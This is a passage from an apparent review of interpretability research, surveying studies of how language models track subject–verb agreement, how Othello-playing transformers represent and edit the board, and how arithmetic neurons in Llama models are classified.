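This failure is good evidence for a shared mechanism. If the network had separate machinery for each construction, we would have no particular reason to expect one subject's number to end up on another subject's verb. The error also resembles the result of a patching experiment, because the network produces the verb that matches the "wrong" stored value, although here that value came from the sentence rather than the experimenter.

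The successive sentences also count against the first-noun trick, because the unit's activity returned to its baseline after "says" and then encoded the number of the second subject, "friend".

Sixty-one Italian students read sentences of the same four types and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. When the two subjects differed in number, they too missed more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But lengthening the inner part did not make them do significantly worse, and on the hardest sentences they still did slightly better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar mechanism that can track two subjects but would fail on three. This experiment did not test sentences with three subjects.

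*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) reports the same drop in four transformers, even though a transformer has no single cell to fill up. Its attention can return to any earlier word. The four models were nearly perfect on short inner parts but below chance once three more words separated the inner subject from its verb.

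The contrast with people is disputed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a reply by Andrew Lampinen, who found that even after training, people performed near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures. Lampinen also reported that larger language models did better than these people when given a short prompt with some examples. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to what transformers can do, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone why the four models failed.

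### One mechanism or two in transformers?

An early study of the inner workings of transformers seemed to find the same split between short and long distances. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) took sentences such as "The mother behind the cars approves" and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject were "mothers". They then measured how much the model's preference between "approves" and "approve" changed.

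In GPT-2, when the subject came directly before the verb, the effect of the most influential neurons grew towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms, and they found the same in Transformer-XL, another language model. In XLNet, the effect followed the same pattern across layers for all sentences.

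The two profiles may be weak evidence that GPT-2 works out agreement in two ways, because they could instead reflect an extra step of moving the subject's number between positions. GPT-2 predicts the verb at the position of the last word so far. If that word is the subject, its number is already in the right place. If not, attention has to move the number there, and by the last layer activations at the subject's position can no longer affect the prediction.

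Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons mattered in each construction. In one late layer of GPT-2, constructions that linguists would call similar shared more of their top neurons. In XLNet, constructions shared fewer top neurons despite the model's uniform profile, so the two measures of whether a model uses one mechanism give different results.

### Turning singular into plural

Later studies directly changed the number information in BERT, a transformer that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues erased the number information that a linear probe could detect. BERT became worse at agreement, so it had been using that information.

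Number was encoded in different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the subject or the noun directions at the verb did not hurt performance. Most of the information reached the verb indirectly. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40.

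Erasure shows loss, and Davies wanted revision. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to turn one number into the other. They found up to eight directions b₁, …, b₈ that separate singular from plural subjects, measured how far an activation h extends along each (λ₁, …, λ₈), and replaced h with

h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

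Setting α = 1 erases the number, and setting α = 2 reverses it. When the researchers changed every position in the sentence at layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7 per cent of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6 per cent of the time. This result is much more informative than a drop to 50 per cent, because BERT now usually chose the verb that a subject of the opposite number would require.

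However, these figures come from α = 5, which pushes the activation four times as far in the opposite direction as it originally went, possibly outside the range that BERT normally produces. Smaller values of α had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

Where BERT stored the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", changing only the representation at the subject's position in the early layers switched the number of nearly all the verbs. The same change had no effect in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", because "admires" also shows that the author is singular. The common factor in BERT, if there is one, is therefore a way of encoding number that several positions can use, rather than a particular position.

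Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by making the same change to words other than nouns and verbs. This did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8. The result is some evidence that the change is selective, although prepositions and adverbs may have little number information to reverse.

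### A channel one dimension wide

In newer models, researchers have traced much of the transport of number information to single attention heads. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one such head in Gemma 2B, a multilingual model from Google. At the last position before the verb, this head writes the subject's number along one direction, which neurons in the following MLPs read. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

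The same head and the same neuron track grammatical number in English and Spanish. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found with English sentences while the model processed Spanish ones, it switched from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction switched them from plural to singular. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verbs in only one of the two cases.

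So for this pair of languages, a shared cause explains more than a list of English constructions could. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and treats agreement in each as depending on a single axis.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) broke the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into features (directions, only a few of which are active at a time). Fewer than 100 features and leftover error terms explained most of the model's agreement behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In one of the two routes they described, the model detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs everywhere. In the other, it uses features that detect the end of an intervening phrase to move the number there. But the circuit they annotated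 by hand recovered only 21 per cent of the model's performance, so the description leaves out a lot.

Neurons no longer look so unsuitable. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, built a circuit for Pythia-1B from one attention head and 18 neurons:

1. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns. For singular nouns they are about as active as for words that are not nouns, so singular again looks like a default.
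2. The head carries the number to the position before the verb.
3. Eight neurons there adjust the scores of the verb forms. Some of them work against the right answer.

Yao and colleagues measured the *agreement gap*, the logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. It averaged 3.48 in the intact model, which makes the right verb typically about 32 times as probable. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages cut the gap to 0.76. Copying in activations from the same sentence with the opposite subject took it to −2.29, so the verb that matched the *copied* number was now about ten times as probable as the other. They turn these figures into two percentages:

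necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The circuit came from sentences of the "key to the cabinet" type, but it also worked on others.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase in between | 78% | 83% |
| relative clause, its subject the main noun | 86% | 89% |
| relative clause with its own subject | 76% | 80% |
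| nothing in between | 67% | 78% |
| natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Inside the head, one direction out of 256 had the whole effect. This direction is unlikely to be dormant, because patching the entire head worked about equally well and patching the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing. Searches for such directions can pick up dormant ones, however, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses agreement as a test case for interventions that produce the right verb through the wrong mechanism.

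Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as complete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, and the circuit failed when an adverb followed the phrase. The researchers left out the first MLP because ablating it damaged the model generally, though this MLP may create the number signal. They also chose some of the neurons by hand.

The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the circuit continued to change. Early on, many more neurons took part, and two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number. Later, a head in layer 13 took over that role and fewer neurons took part. Most of ten training runs of a smaller model followed a similar course. A circuit with many neurons is not necessarily a list, and nobody has shown that the early neurons each handled different sentences. We therefore can't assume that the change was grokking, with a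 list giving way to a rule.

### Overlap between kinds of agreement and between languages

Like verbs, determiners and pronouns have to agree with other words, as "these" does with "keys" and "herself" does with "the girl". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units shared across types of agreement in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose responses differed most between correct and incorrect sentences.

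Different tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40 per cent of their units on average. The three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent with each other, and 6 to 8 per cent with other grammar. The greater overlap between kinds of agreement may not mean that the network handles them in a related way, because the agreement units also shared 13 per cent with units that responded merely to a change of noun or verb, which is close to the 15 per cent minimum between kinds of agreement.

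Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that disabling the units associated with a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units, though in one model the phenomenon's units made a difference of less than 1 per cent. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that the study does not verify the units' direct effect on behaviour. That objection is too harsh, given these ablations. However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether disabling the shared units harms several kinds of agreement at once, and they call their evidence mainly correlational.

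*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) patched attention heads in models from five model families, testing 29 languages. The models used more similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject than for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not. English was most like the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs change. The prompts explicitly asked for the conjugation of a verb and ended with a pronoun, so the results are evidence about how models choose a verb form, not about how they remember a distant subject.

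Partial overlap is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies. On average, the circuits preserved about 90 per cent or more of the models' accuracy, but they differed in structure. Circuits for rare and common nouns overlapped about as much as circuits from two samples of the same kind of noun. If the method gives different circuits for the same task, finding different circuits for two constructions is weak evidence that the model handles them separately.

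### All agreement, or agreement across intervening words?

Whether these networks are causally systematic depends on the pattern. The English LSTM is not causally systematic for the pattern "every verb agrees with its subject", because no component identified so far handles both the sentences where the verb directly follows its subject and those where another noun comes between them. Switching off units 776 and 988 has little effect on the first kind, and the units that handle the first kind give the wrong number on the second.

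For the narrower pattern, "a verb agrees with its subject across intervening words", ablating units 776 and 988 without impairing "the boy greets" is evidence of selectivity. Breadth is also good, since the units work across both adverbs and prepositional phrases, provided one accepts a separate unit for each number. The researchers did not set the units to new values, so the only support for control is indirect and comes from the nested sentences. Coverage is limited because the units track only one distant subject at a time, whereas the rule of grammar has no such limit.

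Pythia-1B shows almost the opposite pattern. Its circuit also contributes to adjacent agreement, though somewhat less, so it is a better candidate for a common factor in all subject–verb agreement than for one that deals only with distance. Control is strong for both patterns, since copying the circuit's state usually switches the verb between singular and plural. Coverage is roughly 80 per cent on most sentence types, but the circuit fails on adverbs, which is a notable gap in the narrower pattern. Selectivity is the least certain, because the tests measured only verbs and not what else the 18 neurons do. If "all agreement" includes determiners and pronouns, the only evidence for a common factor is that the units partly overlap.

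As with modular addition, only part of the computation is shared. A network still has to learn, largely word by word, that "keys" and "children" are plural before a common mechanism can carry that information to the verb.

The first-noun trick also remains a problem for the transformer studies. In nearly all their constructed sentences with intervening words, the subject is the first noun, so a head that carried the first noun's number would pass the same tests. Sentences such as "Near the cabinet, the keys to the drawer are" could show whether the head tracks the subject or the first noun. If the circuit tracks subjects, what the head carries should change with the number of "keys" but not with the number of "cabinet".

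## Decoding and editing the board inside Othello-playing models

Matching a verb to its subject requires a network to carry one piece of information, singular or plural, across a few words, while predicting the legal moves in the board game Othello may require it to track 64 squares, several of which can change in a single move. Othello also lets researchers separately study how a network works out the state of the board from the moves played so far and how it works out the legal moves from the board. A network could follow a general rule in one step and use a list of special cases in the other.

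### The game and the model

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc changes colour. A player who cannot trap any discs misses a turn.

The rows here are labelled A to H and the columns 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black can open at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between two black discs and turns it black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, because each move traps one black disc between the new white disc and the one on E4.

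In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. The input lists only the square of each move. It doesn't include colours, flipped discs or the rules, or show that C4 is next to D4. One version was trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest kept for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

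On new games, the random-games model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship model and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. Memorising games cannot explain this low error rate. When Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that opens at C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate on those games was still only 0.02 per cent.

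Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, since a model with ten legal moves available has to rank only one of them first. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the random-games model gives to illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Most later studies use the random-games model, which is known as Othello-GPT.

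### Black or white, mine or yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which have a hidden layer, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear way.

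*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) questions that conclusion because the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. The same non-linear probes were wrong about 25 per cent of the time on the untrained network's activations, which partly answers this doubt. But a trained network might still do only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by using linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. These probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes that classified discs by colour.

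A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when

m · t = 1

A linear probe can only take weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A non-linear probe can compute the product. The earlier probes were therefore probably computing part of the result themselves, but only the last step, translating "mine" and "yours" into colours. Li and colleagues were right that the model tracks the board, although it encodes the board in a different form than they thought.

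A probe might still score well by decoding only who placed each disc, since many discs end up with their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline board on which discs never flip. The linear probe for mine and yours closes 92 per cent of the gap between that board's accuracy and perfect accuracy, so the activations do encode the results of the flips.

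Other models seem to encode the board in similar ways. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that their board features were very similar, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent in a test that did not use labelled boards. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites Adam Karvonen's 2024 work on chess-playing models as evidence that this kind of tracking is not limited to Othello.

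### Changing a disc inside the model

To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in that representation without changing the list of moves. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded the new colour, then let the model finish its prediction.

Suppose Black has just opened at C5 and the researchers turn D5 back to white in the model's internal board. If the model uses that board, its predictions for White should change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can produce the edited board, because Black's move to C5 must flip a disc. A model that had only stored what usually follows familiar positions would therefore have no basis for predicting the new moves.

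Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. They counted an error for each illegal move among the model's top predictions and for each legal move missing from them. Nanda and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream.

| Edit | Errors if the model ignores the edit | Errors after the edit |
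|---|---|---|
| flip a disc, reachable board (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| flip a disc, unreachable board (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is some of the best evidence of control in the interpretability literature. It is also some evidence that the edits are selective, because an edit that disturbed unrelated moves would have added errors.

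The vector used to edit D5 points in the same direction in every game, but the moves the edit should make legal depend on the other discs. To get those moves right, later layers have to combine D5's new colour with the rest of the board, so these edits cannot simply be copying in a finished list of legal moves.

When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer partly reversed the change, so they repeated the edit at each subsequent layer up to the last. Apparently the model keeps adding information about the board from layer to layer, and no single layer holds the only copy.

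In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the edits do not work through dormant directions like those that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2. They could predict the activations of individual neurons during ordinary games about equally well from the true board and from the model's activations along the probe directions. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the neurons normally read the directions that the edits change.

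### One code or 192 directions?

A set of linear probes has three directions for each of 64 squares, or 192 in all. This leaves open whether "mine" on D5 has anything in common with "mine" on G2. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, argue that it does. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels, which all the squares share. It turns the model's activations into a matrix B and scores the label c on square s as

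rₛᵀ B f꜀

The probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. Edits made with these vectors left almost no errors, but Lee and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths for every test case, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would.

The saving in parameters is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks. A probe that chooses among three labels needs only two numbers per square, because only the differences between its three scores matter. So 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters would be enough even if every square had its own unrelated directions. The real saving is the drop from 65,536 to 56,582, or about 14 per cent. The vectors for the squares do form a surface that resembles the layout of the board, so the code has some shared structure, but it could still consist largely of separate entries for each square.

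There is better evidence that different *rules* share the code. Chawla and colleagues trained single models on pairs of games that have the same board. In one variant of Othello, called DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. In a model trained on both games, the researchers edited DelFlank boards with vectors found from ordinary Othello, and this worked almost as well as using DelFlank's own vectors. The model can therefore use the same representation of "mine" and "yours" to test whether a move is legal in either game.

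Another variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (identical directions score 1). Applying one rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Rotating the model's activations from ordinary games also made it predict the right moves in the scrambled version. The board code therefore does not depend on which tokens name the squares.

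### From moves to board

Empty squares are easy for the model to identify, because a square stays full once somebody plays there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer gather information about earlier moves at the current position in the move sequence. For a played square, these heads write a vector that points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads act and 98.9 per cent afterwards.

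The model comes close to following a general rule for this part of the task, since the same few attention heads handle all the squares. Each square still has its own learned embedding, as each number did in the networks that add modulo 113.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. A person would update the board after each move, but each update depends on the one before, and a game can have 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to work this way, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to find the current owner of each disc by a method that works largely in parallel. Part of that method involves attention heads that look only at one player's moves, which fits with the model encoding discs as "mine" and "yours".

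In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues, whose analysis Singh and colleagues build on, traced one piece of the method to a single neuron in an early layer. Roughly, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and the opponent has just played A4. This is correct when the move has trapped discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and D4. An earlier neuron suppresses this one if B4 is empty.

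The rule is a heuristic partly because it applies to only one place on the board and does nothing when the same situation occurs one column over. It also ignores who owned B4 and C4, and whether D4 really is the opponent's. If A4 was legal because of some other line, the neuron pushes the model's representation of the board the wrong way, and other components have to outweigh it. Lin and colleagues often saw the readings for a square switch back and forth between layers before settling, as would be expected from a sum of many unreliable rules.

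Lin and colleagues offered the bag of heuristics as their best guess, but could not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm. One rule worked out in detail is a small sample of the computation that determines who owns each of the 64 squares. Singh and colleagues mention later work by Maar on global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one position in the game to another. If these circuits serve many squares, the computation of ownership is less piecemeal than it appears from the neuron at A4.

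The model has a direction for "this disc has just flipped", separate from the one for the disc's owner. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the flip direction for one disc, which should make the model predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. It mostly did, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 if the edit had had no effect. Researchers can therefore change the model's predictions by editing this intermediate variable, but the effect is less clean than when they edit the board state itself.

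The evidence for a rule in this step is uneven across the four questions. Breadth is good for empty squares but doubtful for ownership, where the best-understood neuron covers one short line. That neuron acts selectively, but it misfires on some of the positions it responds to. Control is moderate, and coverage is poor because nobody has yet explained most of the computation.

### From board to legal moves

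Given the board state, the rule for legal moves is easy to write as a list of patterns. For instance, a move at C6 is legal if D5 is yours and E4 is mine, or if D5 and E4 are yours and F3 is mine, and so on along each line from C6. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns, or 960 without those for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start.

Othello-GPT seems to have learned much of this list. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that detect one pattern, or a few patterns that all make the same move legal, with almost no misses or false alarms across 60,000 boards. The neurons of this kind in three of the later layers together covered about three quarters of the patterns. Other neurons responded to the stage of the game, regardless of the moves played. They could help because some squares, such as the corners, cannot be legal in the first few moves.

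To test whether the pattern neurons affect the model's predictions, Lin and colleagues ablated them in positions that contained their patterns. In the later-middle layers this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5 per cent and barely changed the other moves (0.03 per cent). In the last layer ablation raised the matching move's probability by 15 per cent, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves. They may help to even out the probabilities, since the model learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely.

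Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the last flips. In one of the later layers, these trees explained over 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the model's accuracy high, while removing them made it drop sharply.

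Their ablation test was also more demanding, because it tested the effect of a line separately from the effect of the move. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal and silenced the neurons that respond to the first. If those neurons detect the line, the model should stop predicting the move when only the first line makes it legal, but still predict it when only the second does. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

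| Effect of silencing the neurons for the first line | Only the first line makes the move legal | Only the second line does |
|---|---|---|
| average fall in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% of cases |
| probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons are therefore fairly selective. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability after the neurons for its line were removed, so Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also predict legal moves. The separation was weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, where they suspect more shared behaviour.

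Some of those other mechanisms may not need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes decoded the board correctly with the first layer at which the correct legal moves could be decoded. From about the middle of the game, the moves could sometimes be decoded at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so something like "the square is empty and has opposing discs around it" could be nearly enough to identify them.

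The model still uses the board in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs after move 30, the model averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 if it had ignored the edit. It may use the shortcuts to make a first guess in the early layers and then refine that guess with the board. Late in the game, the probes also become less accurate and the model gives more probability to illegal moves, so the shortcuts may compensate for the model's difficulty in computing the board.

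The answers to the four questions differ between the board representation and the neurons that read it. The board representation does well on breadth and control. Editing almost any disc changes the model's predicted moves as the rules require, even on boards that no game can reach. Each neuron handles its own lines rather than sharing a general mechanism for trapping discs. The neurons have fair selectivity but incomplete coverage. Published tests silenced them but did not activate them to see whether the model would then treat an illegal move as legal.

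A list of lines is still very different from a list of boards, because the detector for D5 and E4 at C6 works in every position that contains this pattern, whatever is on the other 61 squares. In this respect the model is like Davies's Syst, not List. It is causally systematic relative to patterns such as "this line makes this move legal", but these studies provide no evidence that it is systematic relative to the general rule about trapping discs.

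### Many routes to one board

If a patchwork of heuristics computes the board, can the board still be a common cause of the model's predictions? Two short games suggest how:

- C5, E6, F3, E3, F4
- C5, E6, F4, E3, F3

Both games end with the same discs on the same squares and White to move. In both, Black's last move turns the disc on E4 black, along a column (F4–E4–D4) in the first game and a diagonal (F3–E4–D5) in the second. A model with a separate detector for each line would use different neurons in the two games to compute that Black owns E4.

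Both detectors, however, would write to the same direction in the residual stream, which represents the owner of E4. The neurons that predict White's moves would then read this direction in the same way, whichever detector had set it. If a researcher edited E4 to white, the model should start to predict C6, G2 and G4 as legal moves in both games. These predictions would depend on the same representation of E4's owner, even though a different detector had set it in each game.

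Davies's definition allows this because the pattern can begin at the board. Computing the board is a separate process with its own patterns, so a model can be listiform there and still have a common factor in the process that runs from the board to the moves.

For this to work, the heuristics together have to reach the same state whichever sequence of moves led to it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this that uses only the model's predictions. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent.

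- **Compression** uses two openings that lead to the same board. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. It fails on that board if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after the first opening and not after the second.
- **Distinction** uses two openings that lead to different boards, so some continuations are legal after the first and not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first opening only. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real ones.

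Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to the two models that Li and colleagues had trained. They also let the models play whole games while replacing one move in ten, on average, with a random legal move.

| Model | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Fully legal games with replaced moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| trained on championships | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

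The test accounts for part of the contrast. A model of expert play ought to give bad moves a very low probability, so legal moves will often fall above or below the 1 per cent threshold for trivial reasons. Replacing moves gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on that threshold. All of the championship model's games in this test were legal without replacements, but nearly all became illegal with them. Its board is also harder to decode, and even non-linear probes have an error of at least 9.4 per cent.

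The two models have the same architecture and both usually predict legal moves, but only the random-games model reliably treats equal boards alike, as we would expect if its predictions for those boards had a common cause. The championship model seems to depend much more on the particular history of moves, so we can't assume that results about the board in one model apply to the other.

In a later paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reach a more negative conclusion by looking at how models learn new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained a model on 100 labelled examples, and examined its predictions for other openings. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they calculated two scores:

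R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

They then rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the model more inclined to group openings by the boards they produce. The boards that the trained models confused tended to have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on heuristics and recover only as much of the board as they need to predict the next move.

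This is a limit on the model's knowledge of the board, but it does not contradict the editing experiments. Random labels are an odd thing to learn from a code that represents each square separately, because two boards that differ in one disc have nearly the same code but may need opposite labels. The test also used only 210 openings of ten moves each. Training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural tasks. For example, the transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6 per cent accuracy with that training and 75.4 per cent without it.

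Retraining also changes the weights, so it tests what a network can easily learn and is a poor guide to what causes its current answers. Editing the internal board gives more direct evidence of those causes, since it leaves the weights unchanged and changes one disc at a time.

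## Classifying the neurons that language models use for arithmetic

Many of the neurons that Othello-GPT uses to find legal moves each detect one line of discs. Many neurons that language models use for arithmetic seem just as narrow, but respond to patterns in numbers. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues classified thousands of such neurons and concluded that the models calculate with a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

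The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt, such as "226 - 68 =", has two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Division ignores remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The answer had to be a single token, which excludes negative answers and anything above about 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. They left out problems that the model got wrong because they wanted to find the components behind correct answers.

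### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

To locate the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched one component at a time. In the run on "226 - 68 =", for example, they might insert an activation from "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38:

effect = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it. Both terms are relative changes, so a rise in the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as 10, although the model would still almost never answer 38. Measuring logits instead of probabilities identified the same components, so the circuit doesn't depend on this choice.

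In Llama 3 8B, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. The first MLP adds features to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers over 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy information to the equals sign. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number.
3. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at the equals sign build up the answer. A linear probe can read the answer accurately only at this position, and only from about this layer.

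Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20.

The next question is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, which researchers call its faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit to get a normalised logit, NL, which is 1 when the right answer leads. Faithfulness is

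F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means that averages replace every component. It came to 0.96 on average, from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

The circuit alone does not necessarily solve 96 per cent of the problems. If the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 20 and 168 had 20.5, the circuit would answer wrongly, but NL would still be 0.98.

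A high score also doesn't imply a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) searched for one circuit in a mixture of sums and an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for either task alone did badly on the other. A faithful circuit for subtraction might likewise combine separate mechanisms for different subtractions.

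Few neurons in the later MLPs matter much. When Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most influential neurons in each layer (about 1.5 per cent) and replaced the activations of the rest with averages, faithfulness stayed high. Over 16 layers, this leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation.

### Sorting the neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, looked for recognisable patterns and drew up a list of types.

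| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| range | a number or answer within an interval | answers from 150 to 180 |
| remainder | a number or answer with a certain remainder | answers divisible by 8 |
| digit pattern | certain digits in certain places | answers with 6 in the tens place |
| identical operands | two equal numbers | 84 − 84, where the neuron promotes 0 |
| multiple results | two to four unrelated answers (division only) | answers of 4, 5 or 7 |

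Some neurons, called direct heuristics, respond to the two numbers together and raise the logits of answers that fit. Others, called indirect heuristics, respond to one of the numbers, for example when the first is below 50, and often write features that later layers can use.

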